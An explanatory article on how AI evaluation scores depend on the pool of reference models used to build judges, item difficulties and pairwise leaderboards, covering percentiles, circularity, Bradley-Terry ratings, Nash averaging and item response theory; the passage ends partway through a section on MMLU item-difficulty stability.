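# How AI evaluation results depend on the reference models used to build the measurement tools

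## What it means for a measurement to depend on a pool of models

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for marking the results, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. When several models attempt the same benchmark, their marks fill a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table the response matrix. A score is a number computed from the table, the simplest being the percentage of items a model gets right.

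AI evaluation now relies heavily on AI models. An answer key is little help in marking an essay or a page of advice, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Some developers estimate how hard a test item is from which models solved it, usually with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Others keep only the items that existing models fail. Some rate a model by its wins and losses against other models, often with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns those results into one strength number per competitor. Researchers also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, an image or a whole model as a point in a space, so that the distance between two points can indicate how much two things differ.

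The reference pool is the set of models whose outputs, answers or judgments went into building a measurement tool. The target model is the model under measurement, which may or may not belong to the pool. Write S(m; R) for the score of target m when the tool comes from reference pool R. Pool dependence is the change in that score when another pool, R′, replaces R and the target stays the same:

Δ(m) = S(m; R′) − S(m; R)

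The rest of the test has to stay the same too, because scores change for many reasons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as a function of the model's ability, the benchmark and its version, the prompting method, the computing budget and the judge, and concludes that the result "is not an intrinsic property of a model". The pool can affect the result through several of these, most obviously the judge and the choice of items. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, compared two small language models on a set of science questions. One trailed the other by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt held no solved examples and led by 16.6 points when it held two. No reference model changed, so this reversal is not pool dependence.

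Educational testers have long used the term "invariance" for the ideal in which Δ(m) is zero for every target and every reasonable choice of pool. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), scaling methods from Thorndike's in 1919 to Rasch's in 1960 all tried to remove the effects of the particular group that took the test. Those groups were made up of people, but the same problem arises with a pool of models.

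### Three ways a result can change

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Its percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that scores lower, plus half of any ties. If eight of the ten models in pool R score below 70 and the other two score above it, the model is at the 80th percentile. If only four of the ten models in pool R′ score below 70 and the other six score above it, the same answers put the model at the 40th percentile. The change from R to R′, Δ(m), is −40 percentile points.

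How much harm this does depends on what happens to the other targets. There are three cases.

In a uniform shift, Δ(m) is the same for every target. Only the zero point of the scale moves, as when a surveyor measures heights from a different sea level, and the gaps between models stay as they were. *From Jumps to Signatures*, a 2026 paper on models that generate sequences of events, contains a clean example. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) divides a model's score on each dataset by the score of a fixed reference model and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. On a logarithmic scale, with D datasets, that becomes

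log S(m; ref) = (1/D) Σ log sᵢ(m) − (1/D) Σ log sᵢ(ref)

The reference model appears only in the last term, which is the same for every target, so that term cancels in the difference between two targets' log scores.

In an order-preserving change, the targets move by different amounts but none overtakes another. Percentiles change this way when the pool changes. Suppose the example has a second target, with 76 correct answers. If both of the stronger models in R score above 80, and three of the six stronger models in R′ score between 70 and 76, the second target is at the 80th percentile of R and the 70th percentile of R′. The six-question difference between the two targets then produces no percentile gap in R and a thirty-point gap in R′. No choice of pool can put the second target below the first, because a higher raw score never gives a lower percentile.

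A milder form of this dependence occurs when a benchmark expresses every score as a percentage of the best model's score. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running evaluation of language models, does this with a top score of 93.67 and allows for recalculating the relative scores when a stronger model arrives. A model with an absolute score of 80 gets a relative score of 85.4. If a new leader reached 98, that model's relative score would fall to 81.6, and every gap between the existing models would shrink by the same proportion.

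In a target-specific change, Δ(m) differs between targets in no fixed order, so a comparison between them can reverse. Taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios to a reference model, instead of the geometric mean, is enough to produce such a change. The table uses invented scores for two targets, A and B, on two tasks. Reference model P scores 10 and 50, and reference model Q scores 25 and 20.

| Target | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average ratio to P | Average ratio to Q |
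|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

B has the higher average when scores are divided by P's, and A has the higher average when they are divided by Q's. Dividing by a low score produces a large ratio, so a task counts for more in the average when the reference model does badly on it. P does badly on the first task, where B outscores A, so using P as the reference favors B. With the geometric mean, A and B tie under both references.

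Whether changing the pool moves only the zero point can also depend on the units. Costa fitted a line between six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores differed only by a constant shift. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 after a conversion to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. This comparison used few models and involved two versions of a test rather than two reference pools, but a claim that only the zero point moved between pools would also apply only to a particular scale.

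How the score will be used also matters. Moses recounts the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales, in which an ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any transformation that preserves order, while an interval scale, where equal differences have equal meaning, keeps its meaning only under linear ones. Percentiles from any pool that separates two models are enough to show which is better, but someone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up must compare the gaps between scores, and percentiles from a changing pool will mislead them.

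A common check on pool dependence is the correlation between scores under two pools. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, varied which of three models wrote the reference answers for a Japanese benchmark and found a correlation above 0.999. This is good evidence against large changes specific to individual models among those they tested. But an ordinary correlation stays the same when every score shifts by a constant or is multiplied by the same positive factor, so it cannot rule out either change.

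### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced measurement

The percentile in the example is a norm-referenced score. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organisation, defines norm referencing as giving scores meaning through the performance of one or more groups, called norm groups. Criterion referencing instead compares each test-taker with a fixed standard. For example, "answers 70 percent of these questions correctly" is criterion-referenced, provided the questions represent a well-described body of knowledge or skill.

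The testing specialist James Popham gives a school example in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). A pupil who spells 90 percent of the words on a test correctly might be at the 78th percentile, the 98th or the 30th, depending on the norm group, and none of these percentiles shows whether the pupil has learned the words. Popham also insists that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe interpretations of a score, not tests, and that the same score can support both kinds of interpretation.

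Norm-referencing is useful for choosing among candidates. During the Second World War, Robert Glaser, who introduced the term "criterion-referenced measurement" in 1963, tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each with earlier trainees. This suited the military because it had a limited number of places to fill. Similarly, a company choosing one of five models for a job may only need a ranking of the five. Glaser later worked with teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the top, which left too little difference between students for the comparison to be useful.

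A norm-referenced result is legitimate when researchers declare it as such and describe the reference group. The American testing profession's standards, quoted in the lecture notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require norms to refer to clearly described populations with which users would ordinarily want to compare their own test-takers, and ask for the dates of testing. For AI models, the date may matter most, because a pool of models quickly becomes outdated. Some AI papers already follow the spirit of these standards. *WILSON* (2026), which compares models that write diagnostic text from pathology images, describes its combined score as a relative ranking within one group of patients, with "no absolute meaning and no cross-cohort comparability". LLMEval-Fair reports the absolute score beside the relative one.

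A score can look criterion-referenced when it is not. If the builders of the 100-question test kept only questions that the models in R had failed, or if a model from R marked the answers, then the score of 70 depends on R just as the percentile does, but readers cannot tell this from "70 percent correct". *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) describes such a case in a multilingual benchmark whose official answers came from two annotators. A software default settled ties by position, which made the official answers agree more often with one annotator than with the other in all six languages, by 2.7 to 12.9 percentage points. Systems that shared that annotator's habits scored higher, though neither annotator was more correct. Users could not notice this because benchmarks normally report one number against one set of answers.

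### Circularity

A target's result can depend on the pool even when the target is unrelated to the models in it, as in the percentile example. Circularity is the narrower problem in which the target and the tool share an origin. Its three degrees are membership, kinship and tuning.

Membership means that the target is in the reference pool. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scores answers in Khmer by their overlap with a set of answers written by nine models. Leaving a model's own answers in the set raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models, mostly by lifting the nine contributors above the rest. The order within each of the two groups hardly changed. The remedy is simple in principle, and the Khmer leaderboard uses it by computing S(m; R without m).

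Kinship means that the pool contains a relative of the target, such as another model from the same developer or one with the same ancestor. Leaving out only the target is then not enough to make the pool independent of it. When Loem and colleagues replaced one family's answers with an outside family's, even models from the replaced family that had written none of the answers did worse relative to other models. With an LLM judge, kinship can take the form of family preference, where the judge favors outputs from its own family more than their quality explains.

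Tuning means that developers trained the target with the tool, or used the tool to select it. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that a certain judge scores highest has tuned to that judge, even if none of its judgments entered the training data. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reserve the word circularity for roughly this situation, where an evaluator's output influences the design or training of the system it later evaluates. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of written reports, points out that this can happen by accident, because developers and evaluators may have used the same underlying model or a similar prompt. Tuning is also the hardest degree of dependence to repair, because R has already influenced the target, and removing the target and its relatives from R doesn't undo that. Only a tool with a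 separate origin, or human assessors, can show how much of the score is due to this influence.

All three differ from contamination, the leak of test questions or their answers into a model's training data. Contamination can spoil a test that people wrote and marked without AI, where there is no reference pool. Writing new questions fixes contamination, but it does not fix circularity if the same judge marks the new answers. Dietz and colleagues list the two problems separately for search systems, and both can affect a single model.

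### New and stronger models

A reference pool can only contain models that already exist, but people most want results for the newest model, which may be stronger than everything in the pool or unlike it. Using a tool on such a target is extrapolation, and it can fail. In the percentile example, the tool can't distinguish between targets that outscore the whole pool. If all ten models in the pool score below 70, a target with 70 correct answers and a target with 95 are both at the 100th percentile.

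Other tools can fail less visibly. Dietz and colleagues warn that researchers usually validate LLM judges on current systems and assume the judges will also recognise the best future systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a case in which methods that relied on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before they answer.

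Developers and governments use evaluations to decide which AI systems need stronger safeguards, including against misuse in biochemistry and cyberattacks. Underestimating a model's capability can lead to its public release with safeguards meant for a weaker model, while overestimating it can hold back a model that poses no such danger. When the decision depends on a fixed threshold, shifting every model's score by the same amount can cause either mistake, even though the ranking of the models stays correct.

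## Win rates and ratings computed against other models

When a score is computed from wins against other models, the reference pool includes those opponents and any LLM judge that picks the winners. Three such scores are common: the win rate against one baseline model, the mean win rate against every other model on a leaderboard, and the Bradley-Terry strength. All three start from comparisons between two models. Either both models answer the same prompt and a person or an LLM judge picks the better answer, or both take the same test and the model with the higher mark wins.

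### From wins to scores

In this section, p(m, j) is the share of comparisons that model m wins against model j, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rate against a baseline model b is p(m, b). AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, uses OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline, and a judge compares each target model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. This method needs few comparisons because each new model is compared only with the baseline.

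The mean win rate averages over all the other models. On a leaderboard of n models it is

MWR(m) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ p(m, j), summed over every j other than m

The best-known user of this score was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark whose early versions ranked models on 16 groups of tasks called scenarios. A model won a scenario against another model if it scored higher, and its wins were averaged over opponents and scenarios. This rule is closely related to the Borda count from voting theory, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the two rules always produce the same order when the scenarios are the voters and there are no ties.

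The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability of a win to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Equal strengths mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Put another way, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in strength. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these are the strengths that maximize

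log L = Σ Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j), summed over all ordered pairs

Language-model leaderboards commonly fit a Bradley-Terry model to their pairwise votes, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026). In practice, this is a logistic regression. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about the scientific literature, enters each comparison as a row with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else. The fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. Leaderboards often convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

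The formula uses only differences in strength, so the zero point is a convention. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, fixed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) fixes the same model at 0 instead. This shifts all ratings equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a change of opponents can affect the results much more.

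### Removing or copying a competitor

The table shows invented results for three models.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 0.575 |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 0.625 |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 0.300 |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest mean win rate because it beats C much more often than A does. Changing the other models on the leaderboard changes this result even when A and B stay the same. Without C, A leads with 0.55 to B's 0.45. Adding an exact copy of C instead raises A to 0.583 and B to 0.683, which doubles B's lead from 0.05 to 0.10.

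With k copies of C on the leaderboard, B's lead over A is

(0.2k − 0.1) / (k + 1)

This is −0.1 when k is zero and, as k grows, approaches 0.2, which is B's lead when C is the baseline. A mean win rate averages the win rates against each baseline, so adding copies of a model increases its weight.

Bradley-Terry does not escape the problem. In a balanced round robin every pair of models meets the same number of times, N. At the maximum of log L, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which gives

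total wins of i = N Σ P(i beats j), summed over every j other than i

The fitted strengths therefore have to reproduce each model's total number of wins. If model i is stronger than model k, it has a better predicted chance than k against every third model and a better than even chance against k itself. Its predicted total is then higher than k's, so its actual total must be higher too. So in a balanced round robin, Bradley-Terry ranks the models exactly as total wins and mean win rate do. In the example, it gives B a strength of 0.92, A 0.78 and C 0. It predicts that A beats B about 46% of the time, although A actually won 55%. Adding a second copy of C increases B's lead over A in strength from 0.14 to 0.33.

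Bradley-Terry is more useful when the schedule is unbalanced, because it can adjust for a model having met strong opponents. How well this adjustment works depends on how well the formula fits the results. If the fit were exact, a stronger model would have the higher win rate against any baseline, and the choice of opponents could reverse the order of two models only by chance. The results in the example are far from fitting the formula. Under the formula, A's odds of 1.5 to 1 against C and B's odds of 4 to 1 against C imply that A should beat B only 27% of the time.

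A real leaderboard has shown the same effect. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the top two of 37 models in a version of HELM, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether Cohere Medium, a weaker Cohere model, was included. Their explanation is that when a model is slightly worse than one competitor at everything, that competitor beats it on every scenario, while other models beat it on only some.

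Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks and another that scores 12, 12 and 8. With only these two models, the second wins two tasks out of three. Adding a model that scores 9, 9 and 9 makes their mean win rates equal at 0.67, and adding another with the same scores puts the first model ahead, 0.78 to 0.67. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to happen often, because developers release the same model in several sizes. They also note that a developer could exploit it by submitting many slightly damaged versions of its own model. However, the swap at the top of HELM is only one case, and the lead was already uncertain. When they redrew the test examples at random, neighboring models at the top changed places about 22% of the time.

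Some of Stanford's later leaderboards rank models by average score instead, including CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), which covers seven Arabic-language tests. Adding a model to such a leaderboard can't change the other models' scores. Scores on *HELM Arabic* can still depend partly on another model, because a model grades one of the seven tests. Averaging also requires scores on comparable scales, and tests on which the models differ widely affect the ranking more than tests on which they all do about equally well.

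Replacing the mean win rate with the average score also makes a ranking easier to manipulate by training on the test. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the average score. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 44.5 and 16. A huge gain on one task can raise an average a lot, but it can't add more than one win per opponent. These calculations keep the list of competitors fixed, so they don't cover a developer who adds weak models, which can shift the mean win rate but not the average score.

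### Non-transitive judgments and the choice of baseline

Preferences are transitive if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the judge instead prefers C to A, the preferences form a cycle. Leaderboards with one baseline rely not only on the absence of cycles but also on the sizes of the preferences being consistent with each other. The example above has no cycle, yet A ranks above B when the baseline is A or B, and B ranks above A when the baseline is C.

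Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of failure on AlpacaEval, using 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. LLM judges often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so they had the judges compare each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

Cycles and similar contradictions were common on individual instructions. Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models, some far apart in ability and some close together. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every set. Much of the non-transitivity came from position bias, which affected more than 96% of instructions with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. But not all of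 it did, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where its preferences did not depend on the order of the responses. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity.

After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models in their main setting. A few cycles appeared when they assigned positions at random and asked the judge only once. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent, which is a milder failure. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

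Small discrepancies like this were enough to change the ranking. Using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them. On average, 61% of models held the same place in a given pair of rankings. This measure is strict because two neighboring models that swap places count as two changes, even if they perform almost equally well. The results show that an exact rank on a single-baseline leaderboard means little, but not that strong models fell to the bottom.

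Xu and colleagues then replaced the baseline with a round robin, comparing every model with every other, and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the results. They compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes and served as the reference. Both the baseline and round-robin methods corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Ranking method | Spearman correlation with Arena | Kendall correlation with Arena |
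|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one baseline | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin with Bradley-Terry | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings place in the same order, minus the share they place in opposite orders. Twenty models form 190 pairs. With the correction for length, AlpacaEval's ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena's on 17 pairs and the round robin's disagreed on 13. Without the correction, the counts were 35 and 30. The tournament therefore improved agreement by four or five pairs, a modest gain on 20 models, while the length correction improved it by 17 or 18. Chatbot Arena is also not a neutral standard, since its ratings are themselves Bradley-Terry strengths that depend on a pool of models.

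Adding a model to a leaderboard of M models takes one match with a fixed baseline but, by Xu and colleagues' count, M − 1 matches in a round robin, each over the full set of instructions. To reduce the number of matches, they propose SWIM, a tournament modeled on the Swiss system in chess, where players face opponents with similar results. SWIM repeatedly matches the new model with one near its current estimated strength, as in a binary search, and needs only about log₂ M matches. For a leaderboard of 20 models, that means 5 matches instead of 19. SWIM's agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to the round robin's.

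The results of both tournaments still depend on the pool. In a round robin, a model's result depends on the average opponent instead of a single one, and the example with A, B and C was a round robin. SWIM concentrates the matches on a few models of similar strength, so a rating depends more on which models those are. The judge also stays the same throughout, so any preference it has for models related to it remains.

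### Relatives in the pool

Model families matter because near-copies are the competitors most likely to break the Bradley-Terry formula. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes over 129 models. They added a multiplier k to the formula,

log-odds that i beats j = kᵢⱼ (βᵢ − βⱼ)

and estimated it separately for different kinds of relatives, with k = 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. In other words, people separate relatives more decisively than the ratings predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

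A likely reason is that two related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the comparison depends on the few details in which one is better. Comparisons between unrelated models depend more on taste. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording predicted the effect better than similar meaning did, though they can't tell whether the effect arises within each vote or because different voters care about different things.

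This caused the swap on HELM, since a weaker sibling is an unusually easy opponent. The same effect hardly changed the order on Chatbot Arena. Correcting for family relations moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and the most affected one by 8, and no two siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which kept the influence of relatives small. Relatives would have more influence on a leaderboard of a dozen models, half of them from one family.

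The effect of adding a copy of a model also depends on how many answers a voter sees at once. In two-way comparisons, a copy of C helps whichever model beats C most easily. When voters choose among three answers, a copy of C should take votes from C, because people who like one also like the other. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues gave four LLM judges sets of three answers. They compared sets that contained two sibling models with sets in which an unrelated model of equal strength replaced one sibling. The odds that a judge chose the third model over the sibling found in both kinds of set were about 10% higher when both siblings were present. The estimate fell to 3% when they compared choices within single prompts, and the interval then included zero. Part of the effect may reflect siblings doing well on the same prompts.

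### Ratings that ignore copies

Some rating methods guarantee that an exact copy of a competitor changes nobody else's rating. Researchers call this property clone invariance. The best-known example is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It treats evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a competitor, and the player whose competitor is stronger in that matchup gains at the other's expense. At a Nash equilibrium neither player can do better by changing their way of choosing. The equilibrium gives each competitor j a weight qⱼ, the probability of choosing it, and a model's rating is its average result against opponents with these weights:

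rating(m) = Σ qⱼ (p(m, j) − ½)

If several equilibria exist, the method picks the one that spreads the weights most evenly. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each competitor gets a weight of one third. Adding a second rock splits that third between the two rocks and doesn't change any rating.

In the example with A, B and C, A beats both other models, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on A. The ratings are 0 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.10 for C, however many copies of C the pool contains. Using A as a single baseline would give the same result. Removing A would put all the weight on B and change C's rating to −0.30. The same would happen if A's win rate against B fell from 55% to 49%, which could easily be noise. Copies therefore don't affect Nash averaging, but the ratings still depend on which distinct models are in the pool, and they can change sharply when results at the top change slightly.

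Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They recommend the method for a diverse set of competitors and tasks, and warn that it takes control away from the user. This loss is clearest when the game is between models and tasks, because the equilibrium then also sets how much each task counts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the final ratings may depend on only a few tasks, even with plenty of data on others. It also points out that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give an important task extra weight.

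Nash averaging covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Earlier extensions to games with more players lost the guarantee about copies, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method that keeps it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the same problem in training, where near-identical answers can distort the preference model that developers fit to people's choices between answers. Its guarantees extend to approximate copies but assume enough comparisons between every pair of alternatives, and its example of harm doesn't show how common such copies are in practice.

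A simpler remedy is to weight each family of models equally, so that C and its copy each count as half an opponent. This restores the original mean win rates of 0.575 for A and 0.625 for B. But it requires deciding what counts as a family, and no weight is obviously correct for models that are related but not identical, such as Cohere XXL and Cohere Medium. It also leaves B ahead of A, because C is still in the pool.

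*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of Bradley-Terry: a single strength score per model can misrepresent groups of users who want different things. Its method selects the top k models so that at most a fraction of users on the order of 1/k prefer any excluded model to all k. Bradley-Terry rankings of real Arena data can violate this condition. The method requires each user to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, and its guarantee still covers only the models that entered.

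Comparing two models directly is the surest way to keep other models from affecting the result when the only question is which of the two is better. In simulations based on their Arena results, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between related models gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes spread over other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected, because the error came from the formula. Ranking a whole leaderboard by direct comparison would take many more votes, since 20 models would need 190 separate sets. Even then, the votes would not settle which model comes first if some models beat each other in a cycle.

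## Item difficulty estimated from models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) uses a table of models' right and wrong answers to estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test item, both on one scale. The models in that table are the reference pool. IRT's simplest formula is the Bradley-Terry formula used to compare models with each other, except that an item replaces the second model, and the first model wins by answering correctly. Researchers use the estimates to rank models, choose informative questions and find faulty ones.

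### From the answer table to abilities and difficulties

In the one-parameter model, model m has ability θₘ, item j has difficulty bⱼ, and

P(m passes j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bⱼ))

A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. As with Bradley-Terry strengths, a lead of one unit means a 73% chance, and a deficit of one unit means 27%. As Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, point out, this formula assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops the assumption and gives each item its own discrimination aⱼ:

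P(m passes j) = 1 / (1 + e^−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the item's discrimination is 2, and 62% of the time if it is 0.5. Longer versions of the formula add a guessing rate, and a ceiling for items that even the best models sometimes fail.

At the start, both the models' abilities and the item parameters are unknown. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one way to estimate both. The procedure starts with a guess at the item parameters and finds the abilities that best explain the answers. It then holds those abilities fixed, re-estimates the item parameters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. Another common method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, estimates the item parameters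 by averaging over that curve, and then estimates each model's ability. With either method, an item's estimated difficulty depends on how able the models that answered it seem to be, which depends on their answers to the other items.

Once the item parameters are in place, the best-fitting ability for model m satisfies

Σ aⱼ xₘⱼ = Σ aⱼ P(m passes j), summed over the items that m answered

where xₘⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is the model's score, with each right answer weighted by the item's discrimination. In the one-parameter model all the weights are equal, so models that answer the same items rank by their number of right answers, whatever the difficulties. Changing the pool can stretch or squeeze the gaps between them but cannot reverse their order. In the two-parameter model the pool also determines the weights, and then the order can change. It can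 change in the one-parameter model too if the models answered different items, because the same number of right answers implies more ability on harder items.

### Why the pool sets the zero and the unit

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the zero point is a convention. Takayama and Shimizu show that in the two-parameter model the unit is one too. For any shift c and any positive factor s, the values

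θ* = (θ − c) / s,  b* = (b − c) / s,  a* = s·a

fit the answers exactly as well as θ, b and a do. The answers therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit, and the analyst has to choose them. A common choice is to give abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the pool itself the ruler. An item with difficulty 0 is then one that an average model in the pool passes half the time.

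Suppose a newer pool averages 1 on the old scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An item that had difficulty 1 now has difficulty 0, and a target that had ability 1.5 now has ability 1. The target looks weaker, although its answers are the same. Gaps between models have doubled, and discriminations have halved. This kind of pool dependence preserves order and is easy to undo by linking, which uses items common to both calibrations (anchor items) to convert one scale into the other.

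### The invariance claim and its conditions

In IRT, item parameters are supposed to be the same whichever models took the test, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The percentage of models that pass an item, by contrast, depends on the pool. Take an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If every model in a pool has ability −1, 27% of them pass it, and if every model has ability 1, 73% do. IRT puts the item's difficulty at 0 in both cases, because results on the other items show that the second pool is two units stronger. This property would be useful in AI evaluation because the available models change every few months.

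The promise follows from the formula, so it holds only where the formula describes the answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), a paper on testing what people know about AI, names two conditions, unidimensionality and local independence. Unidimensionality means that a single trait explains the answers to all items, and local independence means that each answer depends only on that trait and not on the answers to other items. A further condition is that an item must behave the same way for all groups at equal ability. A violation of this condition is called differential item functioning (DIF). Takayama and Shimizu list the condition among the assumptions of their method, and fitting the model does not make it true. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, questions whether the condition holds between language models, because developers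 fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. The paper still accepts leaderboards as a way to rank performance on a dataset.

Safety benchmarks do not all measure a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter item response model to each of eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 language models. Models with high ability on HarmBench, which scores refusal of harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which scores willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. If all the items were put on one scale, a pool of very cautious models would make the HarmBench items look easy and the OR-Bench-Hard items look hard, and a pool of permissive models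 would do the opposite.

### An example where invariance fails

Suppose a test has recall items, which ask for facts, and calculation items. Item difficulties are estimated separately from two pools of AI models, one of non-reasoning models, which answer immediately, and one of reasoning models, which work through a problem first. Suppose also that all models within a pool are equally able and that the one-parameter item response model applies. The pass rates are invented. Both calibrations use the recall items as anchors and set their difficulty to 0.

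| Pool | Recall items passed | Calculation items passed | Difficulty of calculation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 50% | 27% | +1 |
| Reasoning models | 50% | 73% | −1 |

A new model takes only the calculation items and passes half of them. Its estimated ability therefore equals their difficulty, which is +1 if non-reasoning models calibrated the test and −1 if reasoning models did. Another new model takes only the recall items, passes half, and gets an ability of 0 under both calibrations. The first model therefore scores one unit above the other under the non-reasoning calibration and one unit below it under the reasoning calibration.

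Linking cannot fix this, because the two calibrations already share a zero point. If the calculation items were the anchors, the recall items would move instead. Each calibration is right about its own pool, since calculation is harder than recall for the non-reasoning models and easier for the others. A pool with equal numbers of both kinds of model would give all the items the same difficulty and put the new model at 0, and other mixtures would put it anywhere between −1 and +1. Testing the new model on both kinds of item narrows the gap between its two estimates. If the test has equal numbers of each and the model passes half of each, its estimate is +0.5 on the first calibration and −0.5 on the second.

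The two-unit shift in the calculation items here is large, but shifts of more than one unit do occur in real data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated test items with the English originals and found average differences in difficulty of 1.14 units on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1.50 units on MMLU. These differences show how far difficulty can move when something other than a single ability affects the answers, though they are not an example of pool dependence, because the wording of the items changed while the pool stayed the same.

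### Random halves and new populations

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026), an audit of MMLU, offers evidence on how much item difficulties depend on the pool of models. Paquin and Jain fitted a two-parameter model to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models on 14,042 questions. They also split the models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately for each group. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992.

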